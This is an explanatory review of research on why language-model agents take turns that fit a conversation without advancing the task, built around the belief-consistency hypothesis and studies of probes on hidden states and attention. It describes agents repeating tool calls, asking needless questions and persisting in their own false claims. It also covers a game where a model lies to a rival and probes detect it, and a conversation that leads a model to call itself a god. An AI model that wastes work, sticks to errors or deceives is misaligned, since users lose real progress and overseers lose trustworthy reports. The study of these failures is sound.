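# Coherent but unproductive turns in language models, and the belief-consistency hypothesis

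## What it means for a turn to fit the conversation without advancing the task

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Many people now use these models as agents, which work through a task over many turns using tools such as a search engine or a booking system. A turn is one contribution to the conversation. In an agent run, it consists of a thought, which is the model's written reasoning, and an action, such as a tool call. The tool then returns a result. The prefix of a turn is all the text the model has when the turn begins, namely the task, the earlier turns and the tool results.

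Some turns follow naturally from the conversation without advancing the task. For example, an agent might search for a number it already has, or ask the user a question they answered two messages ago. While looking for a training signal for agents, Kim, In and colleagues (2026) proposed the belief-consistency hypothesis in *PAIR*. It holds that the numbers a model computes internally reflect whether a step fits the conversation so far, not whether it gets the task done.

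### A fare in pounds

Suppose a user asks an agent for the economy fare from Rivermist to Stonebrook on 6 October and wants the price in pounds. This example, including the invented cities, is simplified from a task in the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. In the original, the user asks for the fare and later sets a budget in pounds, which the agent has to convert to dollars. *SEAL* (2026) includes transcripts of two models attempting the original task. In our version, the agent has looked up the airport codes, RMS and SBK, queried the fare tool and got a fare of 220 dollars. Every step so far is correct, so this is a clean prefix.

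The productive next turn is to convert 220 dollars to pounds, which gives 154 pounds at the benchmark's exchange rate. But the agent could instead write that it will confirm the fare, and then send the same query with the same airports, date and class. Or it could ask whether the user wants economy or business, although the request said economy. Both turns are unproductive because they fit the conversation but bring the task no closer to completion. The repeated query comes from over-searching, the habit of calling a search tool when the search cannot improve the answer, and the question comes from over-asking.

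A repair turn, which corrects an earlier mistake, does not follow smoothly from the conversation so far. In one of the transcripts, the model guessed the codes RVM and STB, received an error about the route, and told the user that no direct route exists. That prefix is contaminated, meaning that at least one earlier step in it is wrong. The smooth continuation would be to offer other dates or perhaps a train. A repair turn would look up the real codes and query again, which requires the model to act as though its own last statement were false.

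| Prefix | Next turn | Agrees with the prefix? | Advances the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Convert 220 dollars to pounds | Yes | Yes |
| Clean | Query the same fare again | Yes | No |
| Clean | Ask which class the user wants | On topic, though the answer is already there | No |
| Contaminated | Look up the real airport codes | No | Yes |

Such turns appear in real logs. *Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen et al., 2026) reproduces a run on another fare task from the same benchmark. The agent reported the correct fare, $440. The user then asked for a booking on a different route and supplied the access token. The agent asked the user to confirm a first and last name but made no booking. At the next request, it called the authentication tool, then repeated the call for twenty more steps. A second agent on the same task booked the flight without asking for the name. Hu and colleagues chose the case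 as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Agreement with the prefix and progress on the task

A turn can fit the conversation in the weak sense of being locally coherent, which means that it goes on talking about what the previous turn was about. Centering theory, from linguistics, captures this by tracking which people and things stay at the centre of attention from one utterance to the next. *MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) applied a measure of this kind to games in which two models had to pool private information, for instance to find the one person listed in both their databases. If one player asks whether the other knows a Pisces, and the other replies that it doesn't know a Pisces, the exchange scores as coherent even when the pair is only guessing. Letting the models reason before they spoke made the dialogues less coherent but improved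 the results in some of the games. On a similar task, under somewhat different rules, human pairs were both more coherent and more successful than nearly all the models, so coherence and progress can go together, but a high score for one doesn't guarantee the other.

Belief-consistency, which is more demanding than local coherence, is the degree to which a turn agrees with what the prefix claims or takes for granted, whether or not the prefix is right. The repair turn in the fare example is locally coherent because it is still about the flight to Stonebrook, but it conflicts with the claim that no route exists. Grounded correctness is whether a turn makes real progress towards the task's goal. According to Kim and colleagues, belief-consistency and grounded correctness align on clean prefixes, because a step that coheres with a correct history is likely to be correct too, but diverge on contaminated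 ones. They can also diverge on clean prefixes, since the repeated fare query coheres with a correct history but makes no progress.

Two other terms are distinct from these. Sycophancy is adapting answers to what the user believes or wants at the expense of accuracy, so the influence comes from the user rather than from the conversation as a whole. Self-consistency here means a model's agreement with its own earlier turns. It is also the name of an unrelated decoding method that samples several answers to the same question and keeps the most common. That method depends on sampling the answers independently, whereas here the model has its earlier answer in context, and the concern is that it will stick to that answer.

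### How researchers read a model's internal state

A model computes a vector called the hidden state for each token at each layer. The hidden state at the end of a turn reflects that turn and the text before it, and the model uses it to make its next prediction. Attention moves information between tokens. At each token, each attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far and draws most on those with the largest weights. Attention features are statistics of these weights, such as the share of a turn's attention weight that falls on the prefix (which contains the figure of 220 dollars) rather than on the turn's own words.

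A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a property off such numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds everything up and squashes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $\sigma$ is the squashing function, and the probe learns $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, for example, Andreas (2022) trained a small network on 10,000 artificial documents by three kinds of author with different beliefs, without indicating which kind wrote each document. A linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token then identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy.

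A working probe shows that a model's hidden states contain the information, but not that the model acts on it. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) could read from the hidden states of six models whether a task needed a tool, yet by default the models called tools on easy tasks too. It can also be unclear what a probe has learned, because it learns whatever separates its labelled examples. If those all come from clean transcripts, where the coherent turns are mostly the correct ones, a probe that has learned coherence will look just like one that has learned correctness.

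The usual grade for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it scores a random correct item above a random incorrect one. Take the four turns from the fare example, with invented scores from two probes:

| Turn | Label | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert the fare | Correct | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Repair the airport codes | Correct | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Repeat the fare query | Incorrect | 0.7 | 0.9 |
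| Ask which class | Incorrect | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Pairing each of the two correct turns with each of the two incorrect turns gives four pairs. Under Probe A, the conversion scores higher than both incorrect turns, and the repair scores higher than the question but lower than the repeated query. The correct turn therefore scores higher in three of the four pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Under Probe B, the correct turn scores higher only when the conversion is paired with the question, so the AUROC is 0.25.

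Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, so Probe B does worse than chance. It still separates the two groups as well as Probe A does, but in the wrong direction, so reversing its scores would also give 0.75. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the probe tracks something negatively correlated with correctness in this set of turns, and Probe B's ranking is roughly what one would expect from a probe that tracks fit. With four turns, the result could easily be luck, since random scores give 0.25 or less one time in three. Luck would not plausibly explain the same result over hundreds of turns. Using Probe B as a reward would teach the agent to repeat its queries and leave its errors uncorrected.

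### Why next-word training might favour fit

There is a general argument for expecting something like Probe B. Formally, a language model is a conditional distribution $p(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$ over the next token given the earlier ones. In pretraining, the first phase of its training, developers adjust it so that

$$-\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$$

is small over a huge body of text. No term in that sum refers to whether the text is true or whether it gets anything done. Kim and colleagues infer that this training shapes hidden states to capture what coheres with the prefix. An example from Andreas makes the point vivid: if a text starts by offering evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a model that wants to predict the rest well has to work out what else a person with that belief would write. By the same logic, text that follows the statement "no direct route exists" will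 mostly go on as though there were none.

Producing text one token at a time may make the problem worse. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) relays the point that the most likely next token need not begin the most likely sequence. Suppose "Let" has probability 0.6 as the first word of the next turn and begins three equally likely sentences, while "Converting" has probability 0.4 and begins only one. Each "Let" sentence then has probability 0.2. The "Converting" sentence has probability 0.4, but a model that always picks the most likely first word will never produce it.

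This argument is much stronger for contaminated prefixes than for clean ones. An author who has just made a mistake may well persist in it. But the people who wrote the training text mostly had goals, and Andreas's main thesis is that models partly infer those goals from context. If a competent travel agent's log already contains the fare, the natural next step is to convert it. To explain a redundant query by next-word prediction alone, we need a further assumption, such as that the training text is full of double-checking or that the model is unsure how competent the author is.

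After pretraining, developers often train agents by reinforcement learning on task success. In a common version, group relative policy optimization, the model attempts the same task several times, a checker marks each attempt 1 or 0, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. An agent that sticks to its false claim about the route fails the task, so this training should favour correcting the claim. It does much less to discourage harmless waste. A lemma in *SEAL* gives the exact credit: with $G$ attempts and $k$ successes, every success receives $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and every failure $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. With eight attempts and two successes, those values are about 1.73 and −0.58. A successful run that queried the same fare three times receives the same 1.73 as the efficient run, unless extra steps are penalized or run into a limit.

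One training run in the same work looks consistent with this. The success rate rose from 25.1% to 54.1%, while the number of calls labeled "spurious" barely changed, from 1,229 in the first stretch of training to 1,254 in the last. The run supports the point only loosely, though, because a spurious call there counts as an error, not a harmless extra.

### Useless in hindsight, or a poor choice at the time

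Whether the repeated fare query was a mistake depends on what the agent could have known, and definitions of redundancy differ on whether to take that into account. *ET-Agent* (2026) defines redundancy in hindsight. A language model acting as judge sees the whole run and the right answer, and a call is redundant if its result repeats earlier content, goes unused later or contributes nothing to the final answer. *LAMB* (2026) uses only the information available before the action. An action is redundant if it reveals nothing new, changes nothing relevant to the task and satisfies no precondition for a later step. Exploring an unverified possibility doesn't become redundant just because hindsight shows there was a shorter path.

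Decision theory can quantify the difference. *Value of Information* (2026) calculates the value of asking a user a question as the expected gain from deciding after the answer arrives rather than acting now, minus the cost of asking. The same calculation applies to searches. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the fare has changed since the first query, that quoting a stale fare would cost the user 40 dollars, and that a query costs 1 dollar. Checking again is then worth 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 3 dollars, so a sensible agent checks. If the tool's documentation guarantees that fares hold all day, the same query is worth −1 dollar. In both cases the tool may well return 220 dollars again, and a judge working from hindsight would mark both queries as redundant.

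Similarly, *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) points out that one useless search result is weak evidence that a source has failed, since a reworded query may succeed. A model is at fault when it never updates on a long run of useless results. *ToolGate* (2026) notes that a run shows what happened after making a call or after skipping it, but not both, so judging the decision even in hindsight involves a guess about the other option.

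### Three questions about unproductive turns

Three questions about unproductive turns are separate: whether the model internally scores them as good, whether it produces them when nothing has gone wrong earlier, and whether the conversation history causes them. Evidence on one is not necessarily evidence on the others.

Probes measure how a model scores a turn. The researcher can write the turn in advance and have the model read it, but this doesn't show whether the model would have written such a turn itself. To measure that, researchers have to count what agents do when left to run. How a model scores a turn and whether it produces one can differ in either direction. When Zhang and colleagues asked agents about the results of a broken search tool, the agents called them useless 97–100% of the time, yet most of them kept searching.

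Testing whether the conversation history causes an unproductive turn requires keeping the task fixed and changing the history. *Redundant Checks Before Action* (Yin, 2026) did this with a simulated door. The agent had a register showing which key worked, and its instructions said that inspecting a key would only repeat the register and that it could open the door directly. The agent could therefore tell in advance that inspecting a key was unnecessary. With no earlier conversation, it inspected a key first in 14 of 48 sessions, and in three of those it had already named the right key. In another 48 sessions, the task followed a short exchange in which the user remarked that penguins are birds and the assistant acknowledged it. The agent inspected first in none of these. It opened the door in every session under both conditions, so success rates alone would not have shown the difference.

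The redundant checks appeared when there was no earlier conversation and disappeared when there was an irrelevant one. History clearly mattered, but this pattern does not fit well with the idea that a pull towards the earlier conversation causes the checks. Yin tested only one model on one family of Chinese-language prompts, and the experiments do not establish the mechanism.

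## The experiment that led to the belief-consistency hypothesis

A practical problem led Kim and colleagues to ask how a model internally scores a turn. Training on task success alone credits wasted turns as much as useful ones, so they wanted a separate reward for each turn. The existing ways of getting one had drawbacks. A second model can grade every turn, which they estimate takes about half a second per turn. Training can also branch into several continuations at each turn and compare how they end, which takes 5 to 25 seconds per turn. A third method measures how much each turn raises the probability of the known right answer, which is faster but requires someone to supply that answer for every run.

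A probe needs none of this, because it uses hidden states the model has already computed while writing the turn. Scoring a turn takes a fraction of a millisecond, and the probe needs labelled examples only once, before training starts. Earlier studies had found that both hidden states and attention carry information about whether a model's answer is correct. But as Kim and colleagues point out, those studies had mostly tested single answers to inputs without mistakes. An agent in training often makes mistakes, which stay in the prefix of every later turn. The probe has to score those later turns accurately too, because they are where the agent should be learning to recover.

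### Two prefixes, one final turn

To test this, Kim and colleagues built pairs of prefixes that differ in a single turn. They took runs from two tool-use benchmarks, using all 229 tasks in GTA (General Tool Agents) and a sample of 1,000 from ToolBench, which covers more than 16,000 web services. They limited the runs to between three and eight agent turns and set aside a fifth of them for testing, 46 from GTA and 200 from ToolBench.

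The last turn of each run was scored. Kim and colleagues picked one earlier turn at random and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite it with a subtle, plausible error. They used four types of error, each in roughly a quarter of the runs. The right-hand column gives invented examples from the fare task.

| Error type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | The thought contains a flawed inference | The agent decides that a fare in dollars needs no conversion |
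| Tool misuse | The action uses the wrong tool or wrong arguments | The agent queries 16 October instead of 6 October |
| Observation misinterpretation | The thought misreads the tool's last result | The agent reads 220 dollars as 202 |
| Stale memory | The turn relies on something that later evidence contradicts | The agent goes back to a guessed airport code after looking up the real one |

Everything else in the run stayed the same, including all the tool results and the last turn. The probe scored the last turn twice, once after the original prefix and once after the contaminated one. Because the turn is identical in both cases, any difference in its score must come from the prefix. Comparing ordinary good and bad runs would not isolate the prefix's effect, since an agent that has made one mistake may also write worse turns afterwards.

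However, the fixed last turn was written before the error was introduced, so it cannot build on the error. If GPT-4o-mini makes the agent misread the fare as 202 dollars, for example, the last turn still converts 220 dollars and reports 154 pounds. A turn that followed the false history would convert 202 dollars and report about 141 pounds, but barring coincidence, the matched pairs contain no such turn. The pairs can therefore show that an error in the prefix disrupts a probe's scoring, but not that the probe rates turns that carry the error forward more favorably.

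Computing the AUROC requires both correct and incorrect last turns, but Kim and colleagues don't explain how the incorrect ones arose. If a different model wrote them, a probe could score well on clean prefixes partly by recognizing that model's style.

### What the probes read

Kim and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model with about seven billion parameters. During the test, the model read each prefix and last turn as finished text instead of writing the turn itself, and they recorded its internal numbers over the turn's tokens.

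Three probes used hidden states. The first used the last layer's hidden state at the turn's final token, the second used the average of the last layer's hidden states over the whole turn, and the third concatenated the final token's hidden states from the last four layers. A fourth probe, the attention probe, used four statistics for each attention head in the last layer: the largest weight, the spread of the weights, the share on the prefix and the share on the turn itself. A fifth probe combined the final token's hidden state with the attention statistics.

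Kim and colleagues expected attention to hold up better than hidden states because attention determines where the model draws information from, whereas hidden states accumulate content. In their view, attention features can show whether the model attends to task-relevant tokens or merely follows the corrupted story. The four statistics are too coarse to show this directly. In the misread-fare example, the tool's true figure of 220 and the agent's false 202 are both in the prefix, so a head could shift its attention from one to the other without changing its prefix share. The prefix share and the turn's own share also add up to 1, so each determines the other. That is probably why either share alone gave the same AUROC on ToolBench, 0.822, when Kim and colleagues later tested the statistics one at a time in their reward model. All four together gave 0.824.

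The probes also differ greatly in their number of inputs. A hidden state in this model has 3,584 numbers, while the attention probe uses 112, four statistics for each of 28 heads. GTA supplied only 183 training runs. When a linear probe has far more inputs than training examples, it can usually separate the examples perfectly in many different ways, and training does little to favor one that will still work when the prefix changes. So the hidden-state probes might have been more fragile than the attention probe even if both kinds of feature carried the same information.

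### Hidden-state probes lost more after an error

Kim and colleagues trained every probe only on clean prefixes and tested it on both clean and contaminated ones. The hidden-state probes ranked the last turns better than the attention probe did on clean prefixes, but their AUROC fell much further on contaminated ones. Combining the two kinds of features in one probe did not help, apparently because the hidden-state features dominated.

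A fall in AUROC is more informative than a fall in the average score, because AUROC depends only on how a probe orders the turns. If an error in the prefix lowered every score by 0.3, the order would stay the same and so would the AUROC. The error must therefore have changed how correct turns rank against incorrect ones. But the fall alone doesn't show whether the error scrambled the scores or made the probe systematically favour the wrong turns. Under the belief-consistency hypothesis, the probe should favour the wrong turns wherever fit and correctness conflict.

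Kim and colleagues also sorted the contaminated runs by how far back the error lay. On ToolBench, the hidden-state probes' accuracy was about 85–90% when the error was in the second-to-last turn and 60–68% when it was seven or more turns back. The attention-based probes' accuracy fell less steeply. On GTA, where the error was never more than four turns back, distance had a mild effect. Accuracy depends on the mix of labels. For example, if 60% of the turns were correct, a probe that labeled every turn as correct would score 60%.

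They explain the decline by saying that the model's belief has had several turns to settle around the corrupted story. This is hard to reconcile with how they made the data, because they left every turn after the rewritten one unmodified and describe those turns as correct. Suppose GPT-4o-mini rewrites the first turn of the fare task so that the agent settles on the wrong airport codes, RVM and STB. In the next turn, the agent still queries the fare from RMS to SBK, and the tool still returns 220 dollars. The result is one odd turn followed by a normal run, with no corrupted story for a belief to settle around. Some errors, such as a flawed inference that never comes up again, might never be contradicted. In general, though, a hidden state that tracked agreement with the prefix should recover as more of the true story accumulates.

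The good result at a distance of one turn is hard to explain for the same reason. If hidden states reflect whether a turn fits what came before, a correct last turn should look worst when it immediately follows the false statement, yet the hidden-state probes were most accurate in that case.

Run length is another possible explanation. An error seven turns back requires a run of eight turns, while an error one turn back can occur in a run of three. Longer runs may be harder for these probes even without an error, and Kim and colleagues do not compare clean runs of the same lengths. The figures for long distances must also come from few runs. Runs are limited to eight turns, so the greatest possible distance is seven, which occurs only when the first turn of an eight-turn run is rewritten. Even if all 200 ToolBench test runs had been that long, choosing the turn at random would have produced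 only about 29 runs with an error at distance seven.

### What the hypothesis claims

From these results, Kim and colleagues hypothesize that "the hidden state encodes *belief-consistency*", meaning "whether the current step is coherent with the accumulated prefix". They contrast this with grounded correctness, which they define as "whether the current step makes genuine progress toward the task goal".

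The claim therefore has two parts: hidden states carry information about fit, and they don't carry information about progress. The first part is modest, since a model could hardly predict text well without representing what fits. The second is much stronger, and probes trained only on clean prefixes can't establish it, because a probe can pick up fit from a hidden state that also contains information about progress.

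To see how, suppose a hidden state records both properties. Let $c$ be 1 if a turn is correct and 0 otherwise, let $g$ be 1 if it agrees with the prefix and 0 otherwise, and let the probe's score rise with

$$a\,c + b\,g.$$

If correct turns and agreeing turns are always the same ones in the training data, then $c = g$ and the expression reduces to $(a+b)\,c$, so the labels constrain only the sum of $a$ and $b$. After a contaminated prefix, a repair turn has $c = 1$ and $g = 0$, so it scores $a$, while a turn that carries the error forward scores $b$. If $b$ is larger than $a$, the probe ranks the two turns backwards, even though the hidden state records correctness. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, produced nearly this situation in a simple game. Probes trained on cases where two labels always coincided ranked other cases almost exactly backwards, and adding cases that separated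 the labels recovered the truth.

Other work also shows that results depend heavily on the probe. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) studied failed attempts at mathematics problems by Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size. It compared attempts that a single step had made unrecoverable with near misses, from which the model could still have reached the right answer. One probe scored the unrecoverable attempt higher 76% of the time. Another probe, which read the same hidden states but had a different training design, did so 40% of the time. Either probe alone could have led to a confident conclusion about which kind of attempt the hidden states rank higher, but the two conclusions would have been opposite. Correctness probes might also pick up something other than agreement with the prefix. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes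 under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) found that they often follow the model's own verdict on its answer when that verdict is wrong.

### Did the inputs simply change?

A more mundane explanation for the matched-prefix result is that the probes were trained only on clean prefixes. Probes often fail on inputs that differ from their training data, whatever the difference is, and contamination is one such difference.

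Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) observed this without planting any errors in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*. They trained probes on a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to read which of five labels (such as "threat" or "insult") applied to an online comment. The probes scored between 0.77 and 0.83 under the original prompt, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Under adapted prompts that made the model better at the task, the same probes scored between 0.16 and 0.73. Probes retrained under each new prompt scored between 0.74 and 0.80, so the information was still in the model. Padding the original prompt with unhelpful text also lowered the probes' scores.

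The gap between hidden states and attention may have a similarly mundane explanation. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a model's answers and summaries were, then tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. Their measure is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for chance. The figures below are averages over two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

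| What the probe read | Tested on similar data | Tested after training on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, middle layer | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Hidden states, last layer | 0.52 | −0.05 |
| Attention to the previous token | 0.54 | 0.13 |

Attention looks robust compared with last-layer hidden states, but not compared with middle-layer ones. Kim and colleagues took all their hidden states from the last layer or the last four, so the asymmetry they found may be partly due to that choice. The two studies used different attention features, but this does little to support the asymmetry, because Stacey and colleagues found that the share of attention on the context, the closest match to Kim and colleagues' prefix share, was less effective on its own than the other attention features. Stacey and colleagues also found that probes could still read correctness well when trained and tested on the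 same kind of data, so the change was in how the hidden states represented correctness.

One of Kim and colleagues' own results also suggests this. They applied reward models trained on GTA to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and the attention-based models again outperformed those that used only hidden states. They present this as an extension of their finding, but it looks at least as much like evidence that last-layer hidden-state probes are fragile in general, since nobody had planted errors in the HotpotQA runs. The agents would still have made some errors of their own.

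The duller explanation, that the inputs simply changed, also has a weak point. Replacing one turn is a much smaller change than switching to another task, and GPT-4o-mini was instructed to keep the original format, so it is unclear why the edit would do so much damage. A change of inputs would also be more likely to scramble the scores than to reverse them. This explanation would therefore be less convincing if hidden-state probes reliably scored error-carrying turns above repair turns, which the matched pairs can't show. Even then, the probe could have settled on a large $b$ and a small $a$.

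The most useful control would be to train a hidden-state probe on both clean and contaminated prefixes, then test it on new contaminated runs. If performance recovered, this would suggest that hidden states do encode grounded correctness and that the original probe failed to detect it. Kim and colleagues had the data for this comparison but do not report it. They may have trained such a probe as part of their reward model, which starts from a hidden-state score that they call an estimate of belief-consistency and corrects it using attention. They describe the hidden-state part as trained on clean data in the main text, but on a mixture of clean and contaminated data in the appendix.

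In a related check on the attention-based correction, they left one of the four error types out of its training and tested it on that type. This lowered AUROC by at most 0.025 compared with training on all four, so the correction did not depend on having seen each kind of mistake. But GPT-4o-mini generated all the mistakes, so the correction may still have depended on their coming from one model.

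All of these results come from one seven-billion-parameter model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and say they do not know how the bias changes with a model's size or family. They specifically mention designs that handle attention differently, which matters because half of the finding is about attention.

### From hidden states to behaviour

Even if the hypothesis is right about what hidden states encode, that alone does not explain what agents do. The main hidden-state probe in the matched-prefix experiment reads the final token of a completed turn. The model computes that state after choosing the turn, so the state cannot have influenced the choice. Explaining why an agent queries the same fare twice would require examining the state just before the second query and showing that it affects what the model does next.

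Sun and colleagues probed for tool need before the model had written anything. Their probes reached an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96, but the model still made needless calls. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) describes the same gap between internal signals and actual tool calls. Intervening on the signal doesn't reliably close the gap either. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe on medical questions predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.716, but adding fixed directions to the hidden states did not reliably correct wrong answers. Similarly, a model's hidden states could encode that a repair turn fits its history poorly, and the model could still write that turn.

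The matched prefixes could be used to test behaviour. Instead of reading a prepared last turn, the model would write its own after each version of the prefix, and one could count how often it repairs the error, repeats it or wastes the turn. Kim and colleagues did not run this test with their pairs. Their concern about behaviour was that using a biased probe as a reward could give an agent a tendency it did not have before.

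## Whether internal signals of truth follow the conversation or the facts

Several groups had trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, mostly on isolated facts, and some took the probe's score as a measure of what the model believes. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how putting a related sentence first affects such a score. They found, before Kim and colleagues did, that earlier text changes it.

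Schouten and colleagues gave a model a premise followed by a hypothesis. In one dataset, the premise described a picture ("Four children are playing in some water") and the hypothesis made a further claim about it ("The children are wet"). In the other, the premises were facts that supported or contradicted an answer to a school science question. The researchers compared the probability that a probe assigned to the hypothesis with and without the premise, then replaced the premise with an unrelated one or with random characters.

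On the science questions, one probe on Llama 2 7B gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 when they stood alone, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones, as expected, although its training data contained no premises. But irrelevant text also moved the score. Random characters shifted it 1.04 times as far as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise shifted it 0.90 times as far. These ratios ignore the direction of the shift, so they partly reflect random scatter. For a similar probe trained with premises present, the ratios were lower, at 0.52 and 0.58. This fits the mundane explanation for Kim and colleagues' result, that probes are unreliable on kinds of input they were not trained on.

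In another variant, the text called a premise incorrect. If a model accepts that label, the premise should no longer support the hypothesis, but if it relies on its own judgement, the label should make no difference. For example, a model that has learned that New York is in the northern hemisphere could disregard a sentence denying it. Schouten and colleagues compared OLMo 7B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The tuned version was more sensitive to the label in the later layers. Instruction tuning may therefore make a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true even when they conflict with what it has learned, which is close to what the belief-consistency hypothesis predicts.

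They also shifted the premise's hidden states in Llama 2 13B from true towards false along the probe's direction, without changing the text. The probe's scores fell by up to about ten percentage points for hypotheses that the premise supported and rose for those it contradicted. The direction therefore plays some part in how the model relates one sentence to another. However, the experiment doesn't show that the model's answers would change, because it measured the effect only with probe scores.

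### Three readings of a truth probe

A probe's sensitivity to context can be explained in more than one way. Suppose a price list in the prefix gives a fare of 220 dollars, but the airline has since raised it to 240, and the model is playing a dishonest salesperson who has been quoting 300. A probe that tracks truth should score 240 highest. One that tracks truth according to the context should favour 220, and one that tracks plausibility as a continuation should favour 300, because the salesperson would say that next. Belief-consistency could mean favouring either 220 or 300.

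Following the context is often correct. The model cannot know about the increase to 240 dollars, and a travel agent that ignored its price list would be useless. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) notes that following false context is acceptable when the task is to ground an answer in a given text, but not when the task is to be factually correct. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes information that should change a model's beliefs from information that should not. An agent often has to choose between parts of its context. For example, if it has misread a tool's result, it should follow the result rather than its earlier misreading.

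### Conversations that reverse a probe

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on yes/no questions in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. The model read each question with both possible answers, and the probe scored both. They summarized the scores as a margin,

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right],$$

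where $\phi$ is the probe's score before squashing, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ is the false one. A negative margin means that the false answers score higher overall.

Lampinen and colleagues began with a short exchange in which the user declares an "opposite day" and the model gives two false answers. The game makes further false answers the expected continuation, but it doesn't make them true, even within the conversation. After this exchange, the output of a probe trained on questions without context reversed, which suggests that the probe tracked plausibility rather than truth, either in fact or within the conversation. They then added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe had to separate true answers from expected ones, and used this more robust probe in the remaining experiments.

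It still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma had written neither conversation and simply read them as its own history, but a version of the consciousness conversation with Gemma's own replies gave similar results. By the end, false answers about the topic of the conversation scored above true ones, while the ranking on general questions stayed roughly the same. (For consciousness, the "true" answer was that the model has no experiences, which is debatable, so the chakra result is easier to interpret.)

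This is better evidence than the matched prefixes provide. If the probe had failed only because a long conversation was unfamiliar input, it should have done worse on the general questions too. The model's own answers also changed selectively. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts was still 95.0%.

We can't tell from the chakra conversation whether the probe tracks what is true according to the context or what is plausible as the next line, because both favour the false answers. An argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious comes closer to separating the two. The probe's ranking swung back and forth as the model took each side in turn. After the first few turns, the context contains both positions, so what is true according to it should change little, but the plausible next line still depends on who is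 speaking. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun barely affected the probe, even though the story was full of false claims. Plausibility could explain this too, because a factual question after a story normally gets a factual answer.

| Test | If the probe tracks truth | If it tracks truth according to the context | If it tracks plausibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite day, probe trained without context | True answers score higher | True answers score higher | False answers score higher | False answers scored higher |
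| Chakra questions after the chakra conversation | True answers score higher | False answers score higher | False answers score higher | False answers scored higher |
| General questions after the chakra conversation | True answers score higher | True answers score higher | True answers score higher | True answers scored higher |
| Argument between two copies | Ranking stays the same | Little reason to swing | Ranking swings with the speaker | Ranking swung with the speaker |
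| Questions after the sun story | True answers score higher | True answers score higher, if the story counts as fiction | True answers score higher | True answers scored higher |

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as the model playing a role, not as a deeper change in what it believes. They partly reversed the change in ranking in the chakra conversation by adding one exchange in which the model reviews and criticizes its earlier replies. A repair turn might similarly change how a probe scores later turns.

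The tests covered only a few conversations, and the effect varied between models. The 12B version of Gemma showed somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4B version hardly changed. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day reversal, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a conversation, so there was no reliable ranking to reverse.

### Playing a character without a reversal

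The nearest test on a larger model gave a different result. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures. For Darwin, they used a probe to compare false statements he would probably have accepted, such as the claim that an invisible aether carries light waves, with false statements on similar topics that he would have rejected. When a prompt described the character, the model consistently identified as that person. The probe's scores shifted slightly in favour of the character's beliefs but stayed close to its scores for the other falsehoods. A probe that tracked only what the character would plausibly say should have separated the two groups much more.

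Even fine-tuning on examples of the character's speech moved the scores of these beliefs only 5% of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. When a user replied that many experts disagreed, the fine-tuned models kept asserting such a belief 14.2% of the time.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the Gemma result. In the Gemma conversations, the model had already made claims on the same topic as the test questions, whereas a character prompt mainly describes who is speaking. Sturgeon and colleagues also put the statements in the user's turn, so the character wasn't the one saying them, although they got similar results with the statements in the model's turn. Model size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the larger Gemma models changed more than the smaller ones. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may track coherence or likelihood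 instead of belief.

Hidden states can also encode several of these properties at once. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt states a secret bit, and the model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The bit exists only in the prompt, so the probes that recovered it were detecting truth according to the context. They recovered it perfectly even when the expected answer was the opposite, in a model that had learned to lie to the rival every time.

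Small differences in training data can change which property a probe detects. Jayabahu trained two probes on truthful conversations under different system prompts, and both performed perfectly on new truthful conversations. On the same set of deceptive conversations, one probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### Evidence from the model Kim and colleagues used
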